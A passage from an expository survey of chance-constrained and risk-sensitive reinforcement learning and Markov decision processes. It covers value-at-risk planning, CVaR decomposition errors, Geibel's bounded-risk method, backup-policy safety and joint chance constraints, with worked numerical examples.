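Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, c is the cost of that move, and the sum runs over all next states s′. This is ordinary dynamic programming again, because a probability is the mean of a number that equals 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't. In effect, the agent's only penalty is 1, given at the end of the run if the budget is negative.

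Running the recursion for every possible limit gives the following results for the example.

| Limit on the total | Lowest violation probability | Best choice after a first cost of 0 | Best choice after a first cost of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to just under 6 | 0.6 | Gamble | Either (already over the limit) |
| 6 to just under 12 | 0.1 | Sure 6 | Gamble |
| 12 to just under 18 | 0 | Either | Sure 6 |

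The table also gives the lowest possible VaR. At a confidence level of 0.90, the allowed violation probability is 0.10, and the smallest limit that achieves it is 6. At 0.95, the smallest limit is 12.

Designers usually want the agent to earn reward as well. Suppose the gamble earns a reward of 10, the sure option earns nothing, and the total cost may exceed 10 in at most 15 per cent of runs. The agent should gamble after a first cost of 6, because doing so earns reward and lowers the risk. After a first cost of 0 it should gamble half the time, which raises the violation probability from 0.10 to the limit of 0.15 and the expected reward from 5 to 7.5. Without randomising, it can earn an expected reward of at most 5. Once the state includes the budget, the problem is a constrained MDP in which the "expected cost" is the probability of a violation. Linear programming can solve it if the model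 is known and the agent may randomise.

State augmentation is exact, but it makes the problem larger. If costs are whole numbers and the limit is 1,000, the planner needs 1,002 copies of every state, one for each remaining budget from 0 to 1,000 and one for "over the limit". With two such limits, it needs about a million copies of each state. Xu and Mannor proved in 2011 that maximising the probability of reaching a target total is NP-hard, so a method that is fast on every problem is unlikely to exist. The running time of their algorithm grows with the size of the numbers, so measuring costs in cents instead of dollars makes the work about 100 times greater. When costs vary continuously, the planner has to round them. Several researchers have considered the approach inefficient in practice for these reasons, as Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) report in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions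 of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. A limit on the probability of entering a failure state avoids the extra computation, since the state itself shows whether the failure has happened.

### From the worst case to a target value

Heger (1994) warned in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* that the expected value can be a treacherous criterion, and gave algorithms that minimise the worst possible total discounted cost. One of them, Q̂-learning, is a counterpart to Q-learning, in which an agent learns from experience what each action in each state will cost. Q-learning moves its estimate a little towards each new observation, whereas Q̂-learning raises its estimate whenever an observation is higher than the estimate and never lowers it.

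A planner that minimizes the worst-case total doesn't need to track how much of the budget is left, because the worst total after a given first cost is that cost plus the worst remainder. But this rule ignores how likely the worst outcome is. In the two-step example, it always takes the sure cost of 6, because the worst total is then 12, compared with 18 for the gamble. As a result, it breaks the limit of 10 in half of all runs. It would still choose the sure 6 if the gamble went wrong only once in a million times.

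García and Fernández's 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning attributes a less pessimistic criterion, the α-value of the return, to Heger's 1994 work. This criterion ignores returns below the α-value if their probability is less than α. Except in how it treats ties, it is value-at-risk, with α in place of the ε used here. With an α of 0.15, the rule that looks at the first cost has a value of 6 in the two-step example, because its total of 18 is rare enough to ignore. The other two rules each have a value of 12. RiskMetrics may date from the same year, but Heger's abstract refers to decision theory, not banking, as the source of alternatives to the mean.

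Operations researchers were already working on percentiles in MDPs. In "Percentile Performance Criteria for Limiting Average Markov Decision Processes" (1995), Filar, Krass and Ross asked whether any policy achieves a given long-run average reward with a given probability. Suppose a machine settles into good condition with probability 0.9 and into poor condition otherwise, and the best policy earns a long-run average of 5 a day in good condition and 2 a day in poor condition. That policy achieves any target up to 2 with certainty, and any target above 2 and up to 5 with probability 0.9. No policy achieves a target above 5.

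Filar, Krass and Ross showed that the achievable targets and probabilities always form such a list of separate levels, and gave an algorithm that finds a policy for any achievable pair. Early rewards do not affect a long-run average, so the difficulty in the two-step example does not arise in their problem.

White (1993) and Bouakiz and Kebir (1995) studied the probability that a total, taken over a limited time or with later amounts discounted, misses a threshold. *Revisiting Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, by Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham, credits Yu, Lin and Yan (1998) with a model in which the policy maximises the probability that the total cost stays within a limit.

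Wu and Lin's "Minimizing Risk Models in Markov Decision Processes with Policies Depending on Target Values" followed in 1999. Their "risk" is the probability that the total discounted reward does not exceed a target x. If Fₙ(s, x) is the lowest achievable risk with n steps left, the recursion is

F₀(s, x) = 1 if x ≥ 0, and 0 if x < 0,

Fₙ(s, x) = min over a of Σ P(s′, r | s, a) Fₙ₋₁(s′, (x − r)/β).

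P(s′, r | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ with reward r, the sum runs over all pairs (s′, r), and β is the discount factor. The agent subtracts the reward just received from the target and divides by β, because later rewards count for less. With β = 0.9 and a target of 10, a reward of 4 leaves 6 to earn, which is 6.67 in the next step's units. A reward of 0 raises the target to 11.1, and a reward of 1 leaves it at 10.

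For a finite number of steps, Wu and Lin proved that some deterministic policy is optimal if it may depend on the state, the target and the step. They also proved that the lowest risk, as a function of the target, is itself a distribution function. Similarly, in the two-step example, the highest probability of staying within the limit rises from 0.4 to 0.9 to 1 as the limit rises, as the distribution function of a single random cost would. But no single rule achieves all three probabilities, because achieving 0.4 requires gambling after a first cost of 0 and achieving 0.9 requires not gambling.

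Wu and Lin found mistakes in earlier arguments that an optimal policy exists when there are infinitely many steps, and they left open whether one exists in general. Their results are for planning with known probabilities, so the agent does not have to learn those probabilities.

### A percentile over models

In "Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty" (2010), Delage and Mannor took the percentile of a policy's expected total across possible models. The models differ in their rewards or transition probabilities, and a policy has one expected total in each.

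The difference shows when the uncertainty about the gamble in the two-step example is instead about which model is true. Suppose the gamble always costs 0 in one model, which has weight 0.8, and always costs 12 in the other, which has weight 0.2.

| Rule | Expected total if the gamble costs 0 | Expected total if it costs 12 | 90th percentile over models | Probability that a run exceeds 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
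| Always sure | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.50 |
| Always gamble | 3 | 15 | 15 | 0.20 |
| Sure after 0, gamble after 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 0.10 |

The sure option is the best of the three under the percentile over models and the worst under a limit on single runs. Its expected total is the same under every model, but half of its runs end at 12.

The difficulty of Delage and Mannor's problem depends on what the planner is uncertain about. If the unknown rewards are jointly normal, the expected total reward of any policy is also normal. The planner can then use the refinery planners' conversion to a mean and a multiple of the standard deviation, and standard solvers can find the best policy. Delage and Mannor showed that some other forms of uncertainty make the problem intractable.

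### Time inconsistency

Planning for a percentile of total cost can also lead an agent to abandon its own plan. Suppose the agent in the original two-step example minimizes the 90th percentile of total cost. Under its best plan, as before, it gambles only after a first cost of 6, and the 90th percentile is 6.

The first cost turns out to be 6, and the agent recalculates. The gamble leads to a total of 18 with probability 0.2, so its 90th percentile is 18. The sure option gives a total of 12. The agent therefore drops the plan and takes the sure 6, even though the plan already allowed for a first cost of 6. An agent that always recalculates this way takes the sure 6 in every run, and its 90th percentile, measured from the start, is 12.

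This is called time inconsistency, because a plan that was optimal at the start is no longer optimal later under the same criterion. It doesn't arise if the agent fixes the limit instead of the percentile. With a limit of 10 and a first cost of 6, the remaining budget is 4, and the gamble is still the better choice. In 2006, Boda and Filar recommended a fixed target for this reason.

Another way to avoid the conflict is to build the recalculation into the measure. Delage (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*, contrasts static measures, which apply once to the total, with nested measures, which apply at every step to the next step's result. Static measures such as VaR are easy to interpret but can be inconsistent over time. Nested measures are consistent over time and suit dynamic programming, but they can be hard to interpret.

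In the two-step example, the nested 90th percentile is 12, the same value that the backward pass gave. A nested percentile is hard to interpret because each step allows a 10% chance of exceedance, and these chances accumulate, as they do with separate limits on each step. Over ten steps, the total cost can exceed the nested 90th percentile with a probability of up to 0.65.

Whether the agent should keep to its first plan depends on the purpose of the limit. A company that runs 1,000 robots and can tolerate about 100 violations needs to keep the first plan, with its gamble, because replanning would lead to about 500. A doctor might find the same plan hard to defend to a patient whose treatment has begun badly, because it exposes that patient to a 20 per cent risk of the worst outcome, while patients who began well face none.

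### Dividing the allowed violation probability

The plan with the gamble has a violation probability of 0 after a first cost of 0 and 0.20 after a first cost of 6, which average to the allowed 0.10. A planner can therefore include the remaining allowed violation probability in the state instead of the remaining budget. This probability always lies between 0 and 1, while an accumulated cost may have no upper bound.

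Suppose the first step leads to state i with probability pᵢ and cost cᵢ. Let Vᵢ(εᵢ) be the lowest VaR of the remaining cost from state i if the agent may exceed it with probability εᵢ. Then

lowest VaR = min over ε₁, ε₂, … of max over i of { cᵢ + Vᵢ(εᵢ) }, subject to Σ pᵢεᵢ ≤ ε.

In the two-step example, the lowest VaR for the second step is 6 if the allowed probability is below 0.2, and 0 otherwise. Allowing a probability of 0.1 after either first cost gives totals of 6 and 12, so the VaR is 12. Allowing 0 after a first cost of 0 and 0.2 after a first cost of 6 gives a total of 6 in both cases, so the VaR is 6, the lowest possible.

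Hau and colleagues proved the equivalent formula for rewards and extended it to any finite number of steps. Their version corrects an error in the quantile MDP that Li, Zhong and Brandeau published in 2022. A quantile can have more than one value. For example, if a payoff is 0 or 1 with equal probability, every number from 0 to 1 is a median. Li, Zhong and Brandeau defined their objective with the lowest such value, but their recursion computes the highest.

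The corrected method finds an optimal policy if the planner knows the transition probabilities. But the planner has to calculate a value for every state, step and allowed probability, and each calculation includes a search over ways to divide that probability.

A similar decomposition for CVaR became popular after Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone proposed it in 2015. Several later algorithms relied on it, and researchers used it to plan the movements of automated vehicles. Hau and colleagues showed that the decomposition can give a wrong answer no matter how finely the planner divides the range from 0 to 1.

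Their counterexample uses payoffs, so higher is better, and CVaR is the mean of the worst half of outcomes. A run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 pays 10. In state 1 the agent can choose a safe action that always pays 0 or a risky action that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. With the safe action, the worst half is the runs that start in state 1, and its mean is 0. With the risky action, the worst half is the 20 per cent of runs that pay −50 and 30 per cent that pay 10, so its mean is (−50 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.3)/0.5 = −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

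The error comes from reversing the order of two choices. CVaR equals the lowest mean that an imaginary opponent can produce by shifting probability towards bad outcomes, within a cap. The agent must commit to an action before the opponent chooses the worst weights for that action, but the decomposition lets the agent choose after the opponent. If the opponent puts a weight of 0.6 on state 1, both actions are worth 4, and at any other weight at least one is worth more. An agent that could see the weights would therefore always get at least 4, but no real policy can do this.

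With VaR, the agent chooses both its actions and how to divide the allowance. It makes both choices in its own favour, with no such opponent, so their order doesn't matter.

The error in CVaR can also lead to a bad policy. In another example from Hau and colleagues, the decomposition gives a CVaR of 100 and selects an action whose true CVaR is 0, although another action has a CVaR of 50. The loss can be arbitrarily large. The decomposition gives the right value for a policy whose actions don't depend on the weights. The error doesn't affect methods that add the accumulated reward to the state.

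Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain the failure by tracking the risk level, the share of worst outcomes that counts at each point. In the example with the promised 100, the policy takes action 1 in state 1 if the risk level there is above 0.5, and action 2 otherwise. The level starts at 0.5 and the calculation leaves it unchanged, so the agent takes action 2. But with action 2, the worst half of all runs is the half that passes through state 1, so all of those runs count and the level there should be 1. At that level, the policy takes action 1.

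No risk level satisfies both requirements. Godbout and Durand prove that the calculated value is correct exactly when a consistent set of levels exists, and too high otherwise.

They also rule out a single policy of this form that works for every starting level. In the same example, the best policies for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach state 1 at a level of 0.5, but each must take a different action there. Godbout and Durand instead recommend looking for the best policy for one chosen starting level.

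### When the probabilities are unknown

The methods so far need the transition probabilities, which a learning agent has to estimate. Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives*, give a guarantee for an agent that maximises a percentile of its total reward. After each run, their algorithm updates its estimates, works out which models are still plausible, and follows the policy that looks best under the most favourable of them. They measure performance by regret, the gap between the best achievable percentile and that of the policy in use, summed over all runs.

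With S states, A actions, H steps per run and T runs, the regret is, with high probability, at most of the order of

(2/κ)^H × H × √(SATH),

apart from logarithmic factors. The average regret per run therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. The number κ is a lower bound on the probability of every value that the remaining total can take. In the two-step example it can be at most 0.1, because an agent that always gambles ends at 12 with probability 0.1. The factor (2/κ)^H is then 400, and with five steps and the same κ it is 3.2 million. Since each step's reward is at most 1, the regret of one run can't exceed H, so with five steps the bound is uninformative until the agent has completed more than ten trillion runs.

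Comparable bounds for the mean reward have no such factor, and Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could reduce it. After every run, the algorithm must also find the best combination of policy and plausible model, and they leave an efficient way of doing this to future work. A Q-learning method for VaR by Hau's group provably converges without estimating a model, but they point out that it has no guarantee on regret.

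Much of the difficulty comes from the percentile, which can jump when a probability changes slightly. Suppose the gamble in the two-step example goes wrong with probability 0.202 instead of 0.200. Under the rule of gambling only after a first cost of 6, the probability that the total exceeds 10 rises from 0.100 to 0.101, but the 90th percentile of the total jumps from 6 to 18. An agent that has to estimate the model can therefore predict the probability of exceeding a fixed limit much more reliably than a percentile.

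In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (September 2026), Lu and Yi maximise expected reward under a chance constraint on total discounted cost, with a fixed limit. Their algorithm uses a simulator that can produce a random next state for any state and action. The algorithm draws the same number of samples for each state-action pair and uses them to form a set of plausible transition probabilities.

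To check a policy, the algorithm recursively computes the probability of a violation as a function of the remaining budget. At each step it uses the plausible probabilities that make a violation most likely. It also rounds the budget down and every cost up. If the result, which Lu and Yi call a certificate, is within the allowed probability, then with high probability the policy satisfies the original constraint.

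The same samples can be used for every policy. This greatly reduces the number of samples needed, because 20 states with two actions each allow more than a million policies, even without including the budget in the state.

The number of samples they need is of the order of

SA × { 1/((1 − γ)³g²) + 1/((1 − γ)m²) },

apart from logarithmic factors. Here γ is the discount factor, and g is the loss of expected reward that the designer will accept. The margin m is needed because estimates are never exact: the algorithm promises to come within g only of the best policy whose violation probability, after rounding, is at least m below the allowed value. With γ = 0.9, g = 0.1 and m = 0.01, each of the two terms is 100,000, so the formula gives 200,000 samples for every pair of state and action. Halving the margin raises this to 500,000. Lu and Yi also prove that no method can do better in the worst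 case by more than constant and logarithmic factors, provided that each action can lead to only a small, bounded number of next states.

The first term is the amount of data usually needed to estimate expected reward in an MDP, so a chance constraint need not require much more data than an ordinary problem, unless the margin is very small. It can require much more computation, however. If the cost per step is at most 1, the limit is 5 and γ = 0.9, the precision required by the proof takes about 6,400 budget levels and 95 steps, or about 600,000 table entries for every state.

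The guarantee also assumes a solver that can find the best policy among those that pass the test. Linear programming does not directly provide such a solver because Lu and Yi consider only deterministic policies here, and they do not claim that a fast one exists. The test can also reject a safe policy if its total cost often falls just below the limit, because rounding pushes those totals over it. If no policy passes, the algorithm returns "unresolved".

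## Limiting the probability of reaching a failure state

A planner must track the remaining budget because small costs can add up over a run. If the only cost is a failure that ends the run, nothing adds up, and a chance constraint is no harder to handle than an expected-cost constraint.

### When a probability is an expected cost

Suppose a robot that falls down a staircase breaks, which ends the run. Give the fall a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0. The total cost C is then 1 in runs with a fall and 0 in the others, so

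E(C) = 1 × P(fall) + 0 × P(no fall) = P(fall).

Keeping the expected cost at or below 0.05 therefore keeps the probability of a fall at or below 5 per cent. No run can cost more than 1, so the usual objection to expected-cost constraints, that a low average can hide rare runs with very high costs, does not apply.

The equality holds only if the cost occurs at most once per run. If the robot could get up and fall again, a policy that fell ten times in 1 per cent of runs would have an expected cost of 0.10 but a failure probability of 0.01. The cost must also be undiscounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fall at step 100 counts as 0.37, so the discounted total understates the probability of failure.

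### The linear programme and the need to randomise

Because the failure probability is an expected cost, the designer can use the theory of constrained MDPs. In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Altman (1999) set out that theory for finite models and extended it to infinite ones. He describes a policy by its occupation measure, which is how often the agent takes each action in each state. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in these frequencies, so the designer can find the best policy by linear programming.

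Without discounting, let x(s, a) be the expected number of times per run that the agent takes action a in state s. Let r(s, a) be the expected reward for doing so and f(s, a) the probability that the move ends in failure. If every policy eventually ends the run, the problem is to maximise

Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to

Σ over a of x(s, a) = μ(s) + Σ over s′, a′ of x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′), for every state s that does not end the run,

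Σ x(s, a) f(s, a) ≤ ε, and x(s, a) ≥ 0.

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. The first condition requires the agent to leave each state as often as it arrives there, and the second is the chance constraint. To recover the policy, the planner divides x(s, a) by the sum of x over all actions in s, which gives the probability of choosing a in s. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* analyses this undiscounted case for models with infinitely many states.

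Suppose a robot has to get through a narrow doorway, and each attempt takes a minute. A fast attempt succeeds with probability 0.90 and breaks the robot with probability 0.10. A careful attempt succeeds with probability 0.49, breaks the robot with probability 0.01, and otherwise leaves it where it was. The designer wants to minimise the expected time while keeping the probability of failure at or below 0.05.

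Let x be the expected number of careful attempts and y the expected number of fast ones. The flow condition is x + y = 1 + 0.5x, and the risk condition is 0.01x + 0.10y ≤ 0.05. The smallest x + y that satisfies both is 1.625, with x = 1.25 and y = 0.375. The robot should therefore make a fast attempt with probability 0.375/1.625, or 3/13, each time it faces the door.

| Rule | Expected minutes | Probability of failure |
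|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 1 | 0.10 |
| Always careful | 2 | 0.02 |
| Careful twice, then fast | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Fast with probability 3/13 at each attempt | 1.625 | 0.05 |

If the robot doesn't randomise, it must either be careful every time or keep count of its attempts, and either way it leaves part of the allowance unused. But it doesn't need to randomise much. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) proves, for long-run averages, that an agent with K constraints never needs to randomise in more than K states.

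A penalty for failure cannot replace the constraint here. With a penalty of 12.5 minutes per failure, all four rules in the table score exactly 2.25, so there is no reason to choose the last one. With a smaller penalty the robot should always be fast, and with a larger one it should always be careful. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes the general point that even with the ideal penalty, the penalised problem has many solutions, some of which can break the original limit.

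Designers may still object to a randomised policy because, as the post acknowledges, randomising makes an autonomous car's choices harder to explain and to hold anyone accountable for. But forbidding randomisation makes the problem computationally harder. Checking whether any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state meets a set of expected-cost limits is NP-hard, whereas linear programming can answer the same question for randomised policies.

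### Geibel's bounded risk

The linear programme needs the transition probabilities, whereas the algorithm in Geibel's *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (2001) learns from experience. Geibel defined risk as the probability of entering a "fatal" state and looked for the policy with the highest discounted reward whose undiscounted risk stays below a limit the user chooses. Geibel and Wysotzki developed the method further in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2005) and tested it on an industrial problem.

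Their motivating example is a chemical plant that explodes if its temperature or pressure gets too high. The reward measures the plant's yield, and they considered it inappropriate to include the harm from an explosion in the same figure, especially if people could die.

Their algorithm keeps two estimates for every state and action: the value V, meaning the expected reward from there on, and the risk ρ, the probability of ending in an error state. It updates both after every move, as Q-learning does, and chooses the action with the highest

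ξV − ρ,

where ξ is a weight on value. The algorithm adjusts the weight as follows:

1. Start with ξ = 0, so that only risk counts, and learn until the policy approximates the one with the lowest risk. If even this policy exceeds the limit, the algorithm has no acceptable policy to offer.
2. Raise ξ by a small amount and continue learning from the existing estimates until the policy settles.
3. Repeat until the risk exceeds the limit in a state that matters, then use the last acceptable policy.

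In the doorway example, V is minus the expected time. Always being careful scores −2ξ − 0.02, and always being fast scores −ξ − 0.10. The robot therefore stays careful until ξ reaches 0.08, when the risk jumps from 2 to 10 per cent. With a limit of 5 per cent, the algorithm returns the careful policy, which takes 2 minutes on average, although a randomized policy could take 1.625. Geibel and Wysotzki accepted this kind of loss because they wanted the agent to be predictable, so they considered only deterministic policies that depend on the current state.

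The first test of the method used a grid of 36 squares, with 11 error squares along two edges and two goals, one of them next to the error squares. Moves went in an unintended direction 21 per cent of the time, and the risk limit was 13 per cent. The policy with the highest value had an average value of 0.46 but exceeded the limit on two non-error squares. The policy with the lowest risk had an average value of 0.442 and met the limit on every non-error square. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between these two that also met the limit.

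Geibel and Wysotzki noted that in 1998 Fulkerson, Littman and Keim had sketched a similar way to combine cost with a limit on failure. The earlier approach was for planning with known probabilities, where the plan must reach its goal with a given probability at minimum cost.

### The feed tank

The industrial problem was to control a tank that feeds a distillation column, which separates two substances. The column works best with a steady flow of 0.8, but the flow into the tank varies. At each of 16 steps, the controller chooses the outflow from 21 values ranging from 0.55 to 1.05. It must also keep the tank's level, which starts at 0.40, between 0.25 and 0.75.

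The average inflow begins at 1.8, falls to 0.2 and later returns to 1.2. At each step the level changes by a tenth of the difference between inflow and outflow. If the outflow stays at 0.8 and the inflow follows its average, the level reaches 0.74 after four steps. With the random variation assumed in the experiment, the level has about a 30 per cent chance of being above 0.75 by then. The controller therefore has to depart from the ideal outflow to keep the risk low.

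Geibel and Wysotzki used a tank-control problem that Li, Wendt, Arellano-Garcia and Wozny had published in 2002 as a chance-constrained problem in process control. The tank's level had to stay within its limits at all 16 steps with a given probability. Li and colleagues assumed normally distributed inflows and solved the problem with a nonlinear programme. Geibel and Wysotzki instead treated any violation as an error state that ends the run. They trained both a fixed schedule of 16 outflows, as in the original solution, and a controller that is given the tank's level at each step.

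The table gives the squared deviation from 0.8, summed over the 16 steps, so lower is better. The figures for the learned policies are averages over ten training runs, each tested 1,000 times.

| Method | Sees the level during the run | Limits met with probability 0.8 | Limits met with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | No | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned schedule | No | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
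| Learned controller | Yes | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The learned controller did best, but it had information that the other two lacked. Of the two fixed schedules, the learned one did about 15 per cent better than the one from mathematical programming at the looser requirement and 29 per cent worse at the stricter one. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of reacting to the level more clearly than any advantage of learning over mathematical programming.

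Geibel and Wysotzki thought the main advantage of learning was that it could handle a wider range of problems. In a harder version of the task, the controller also had to keep the concentrations of both substances within limits. These followed nonlinear equations, and the incoming concentrations had a distribution with two peaks. The method still produced a range of policies, but their lowest failure probability was 6.2 per cent, so none would have met a 5 per cent limit.

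The tank also shows why a measure based on the variability of reward can fail to reflect the danger. A controller that always releases 0.8 has zero deviation in every run, even when the tank overfills, so its reward never varies and is never low. Geibel and Wysotzki tried a risk-sensitive algorithm of that kind, which Neuneier and Mihatsch had published in 1999, and found that it learned this policy whatever its risk setting.

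They distinguished their idea from those in finance for a similar reason. They cited Roy's 1952 paper and later work on "downside risk", but noted that those measures concern a poor return, whereas theirs concerns reaching a dangerous state. They did relate the weighted sum of value and risk to Markowitz's 1959 book, among other sources. The chance constraint was part of the tank problem, which Pu Li gave them.

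### What the algorithm does not guarantee

For a fixed weight and a finite number of states, the algorithm converges to the best policy for the weighted sum if it discounts neither value nor risk. If it discounts only the value, it may oscillate. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 20 steps ahead counts for about 12 per cent of its amount, while a failure at that point counts in full. Judged from the start of a run, the best plan is therefore to become more cautious as the run goes on, but a policy that depends only on the current state cannot do this.

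Discounting the risk as well prevents the oscillation but understates the risk. As a compromise, Geibel and Wysotzki suggested learning with the discounted risk and using the true risk to decide when to stop raising ξ. On the grid, this gave the same policy as before.

The tank has infinitely many possible levels, so they used neural networks to estimate value and risk. With these networks, learning is not guaranteed to converge, and the learned policy is not guaranteed to meet the limit. The operator can still estimate the policy's risk by testing it after training. If it fails in 100 of 1,000 test runs, its estimated risk is 10 per cent, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point.

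### Learning about failure without failing

A more basic objection is that an agent that learns from experience must fail before it can learn what causes failure. To estimate the 10 per cent risk of a fast attempt at the doorway with a standard error of 2 percentage points, the robot would need about 225 fast attempts and would break about 22 times. A limit on the finished policy does not prevent these breakages during learning.

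Failures do no damage in a simulator, such as the one used in the tank experiment, but the result then depends on how accurate the simulation is. The designer can also define failure as crossing a warning level. A tank level of 0.75 need not mean an overflow, so a real controller could learn from crossing it without causing a spill. The probability limit then applies to crossing that level.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, proposed a different approach that starts with a backup policy already likely to be safe, such as braking. Before the agent acts, their algorithm, SAILR, estimates the probability of failure if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy, and the probability if it follows the backup policy straight away. If the first exceeds the second by more than a tolerance η, the backup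 policy takes over. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm treats the intervention as the end of the run, with a penalty of 1, and so learns to avoid such actions.

The rule limits the difference between the two risks so that the agent still has options when the backup policy would almost certainly fail. In that position, a fixed limit on risk would block every action, even one that might save the agent. A limit on the difference allows any action that isn't much riskier than the backup.

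Wagener and colleagues limit a discounted failure probability, which is equivalent to averaging the chance of failure over runs of different lengths, with shorter runs weighted more. If q is the estimated risk of the backup policy from the start, σ allows for errors in the risk estimates and γ is the discount factor, the risk during training is at most

q + (σ + η)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, q = 0.01, η = 0.0001 and no estimation error, this bound is 2 per cent. If η is 0.01 instead, the bound exceeds 100 per cent and guarantees nothing.

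The bound for the finished policy, which runs without the backup, also includes the gap between the policy's total reward and the best possible total in the modified problem. With rewards of up to 1 per step and γ = 0.99, that total can be as high as 100. The policy would have to come within 0.01 of the best total for the gap to add at most 1 percentage point to the bound on risk. The theory therefore gives a much stronger safety guarantee during training than afterwards.

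The backup can also keep the agent away from good policies. If the best policy would trigger it with probability p, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 2p/(1 − γ) in total reward. With p = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 20 out of a possible 100.

Wagener and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots, one rewarded for circling quickly inside a narrow region and the other for running with one of its links within a given height range. On the running task, it broke the safety limits orders of magnitude less often during training than the standard constrained algorithms they compared it with. One version, which used a simple rule based on the link's predicted height, had no violations in training but was consistently unsafe once it ran without the backup. The researchers thought this was probably because the rule blocked every action in some situations, so the agent could not learn a safe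 one.

These results partly answer the objection. An agent does not have to fail often if somebody already knows a fairly safe policy and can estimate its risk. In the experiments, that knowledge came from models of the robots, simple rules or earlier data. The algorithm also used a cost function that rose as the robot approached the unsafe region, so it could learn about failure from near misses. A designer with no backup policy and no model would still need another way to find out what is dangerous.

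If a finished policy completes 299 independent runs without a failure, the designer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its failure probability is below 1 per cent.

### Joint limits when the run continues

Some violations do not end the run. A building that gets too hot can cool down again, and a drone can leave a forbidden zone. The designer may still want a joint chance constraint that covers the whole run.

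The simplest method, used earlier for monthly oil shortages, is to limit the sum of the separate risks. It relies on Boole's inequality, or the union bound. The sum equals the expected number of violations, so the problem becomes a constrained MDP again. According to Wachi and colleagues, Ono and colleagues took this kind of approach in 2015, and most work on joint constraints relies on some approximation or assumption.

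The sum can be much higher than the true probability of a violation. For the earlier run of 100 independent steps with a 1 per cent risk each, the sum is 1 and the true probability is 0.634. The gap nearly disappears when the risks are small. At 0.05 per cent per step, the sum is 5 per cent and the true probability is 4.9 per cent. The gap is wider when violations cluster. If a drone that enters a forbidden zone always stays there for 20 steps, a 5 per cent chance of entering adds 1 to the sum. Limiting the sum to 0.05 would allow such an entry in only one run in 400.

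*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) removed the gap by adding a yes-or-no entry to the state for whether the run has been safe so far. The limit then depends only on the entry's final value. The entry doubles the number of states, whereas a cost budget of 1,000 multiplied it by 1,002.

Like Geibel, they combined performance and safety in a weighted sum, and used dynamic programming to find the best policy for a given weight. They searched for the weight at which that policy's safety crosses the required level, then mixed the policies found just below and just above that weight. At the doorway, the agent chooses at random before the first attempt, and is careful throughout in 62.5 per cent of runs and fast in the others. The failure probability is then exactly 5 per cent and the expected time 1.625 minutes, the same as in the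 linear programme. Geibel's method finds the careful policy but doesn't mix it with the fast one.

### A coin flip between two actions

The method of Schmid and colleagues needs a known model and a run of fixed length. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, considered a system that keeps running. They required that whenever the system is in the safe region, it stays there for the next T steps with at least a given probability. They proved that, under mild continuity conditions, some optimal policy chooses between at most two actions in each state by flipping a weighted coin, where the actions and weights can differ from state to state.

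Plotting each action as a point, with its probability of safety on one axis and its expected reward on the other, shows why two actions are enough. Randomising between actions can reach any point in the smallest convex shape that contains all these points. The best point that meets the safety requirement lies on the edge of this shape, where every point is either a corner or between two corners.

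For example, suppose the requirement is 0.95 and an agent has three actions:

| Action | Probability of safety | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 4 |
| B | 0.96 | 5 |
| C | 0.90 | 10 |

If the policy can't randomize, the best action that meets the limit is B, with a reward of 5. Choosing A with probability 5/9 and C with probability 4/9 gives a safety of exactly 0.95 and an expected reward of 6.67. The best randomized policy therefore leaves out B, since mixing B with C gives only 5.83.

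Because the requirement here applies separately in every safe state, the agent may need to randomise in each of them, whereas with a single limit on the whole run it may need to randomise in only one state.

The theorem describes the best policy, but that policy is still hard to find because the points for each state depend on what the agent will do later. To train such policies, Shen and colleagues replaced the joint constraint with a stricter limit on expected cost and adapted an existing algorithm. Because they replaced the constraint, the trained policies are not shown to be optimal under the original chance constraint. Shen and colleagues report better performance under the same safety limits on tasks from Safety Gym, the simulated robot benchmark.

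### Policies that fail on purpose

When the problem is solved exactly, the best policy may fail deliberately, as often as the constraint allows, if unsafe runs score well on the objective. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) describes this as "hedonistic" behaviour.

*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-step example with two actions. The first has a cost of 0 and always leads to an unsafe state. The second has a cost of 1 and is safe half the time. If the required probability of safety is 0.25, the policy with the lowest expected cost chooses each action half the time. Always choosing the second action would double the probability of safety, and the cost of a safe run would still be 1.

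Whether it is a flaw that a policy can fail on purpose depends on the violation. A designer may accept a building that is a few degrees too warm in order to save money, but for an airline, no fuel saving makes up for a crash. The permitted probability of failure also matters, because a policy that must be safe with probability 0.99 can fail on purpose in at most 1 per cent of runs.

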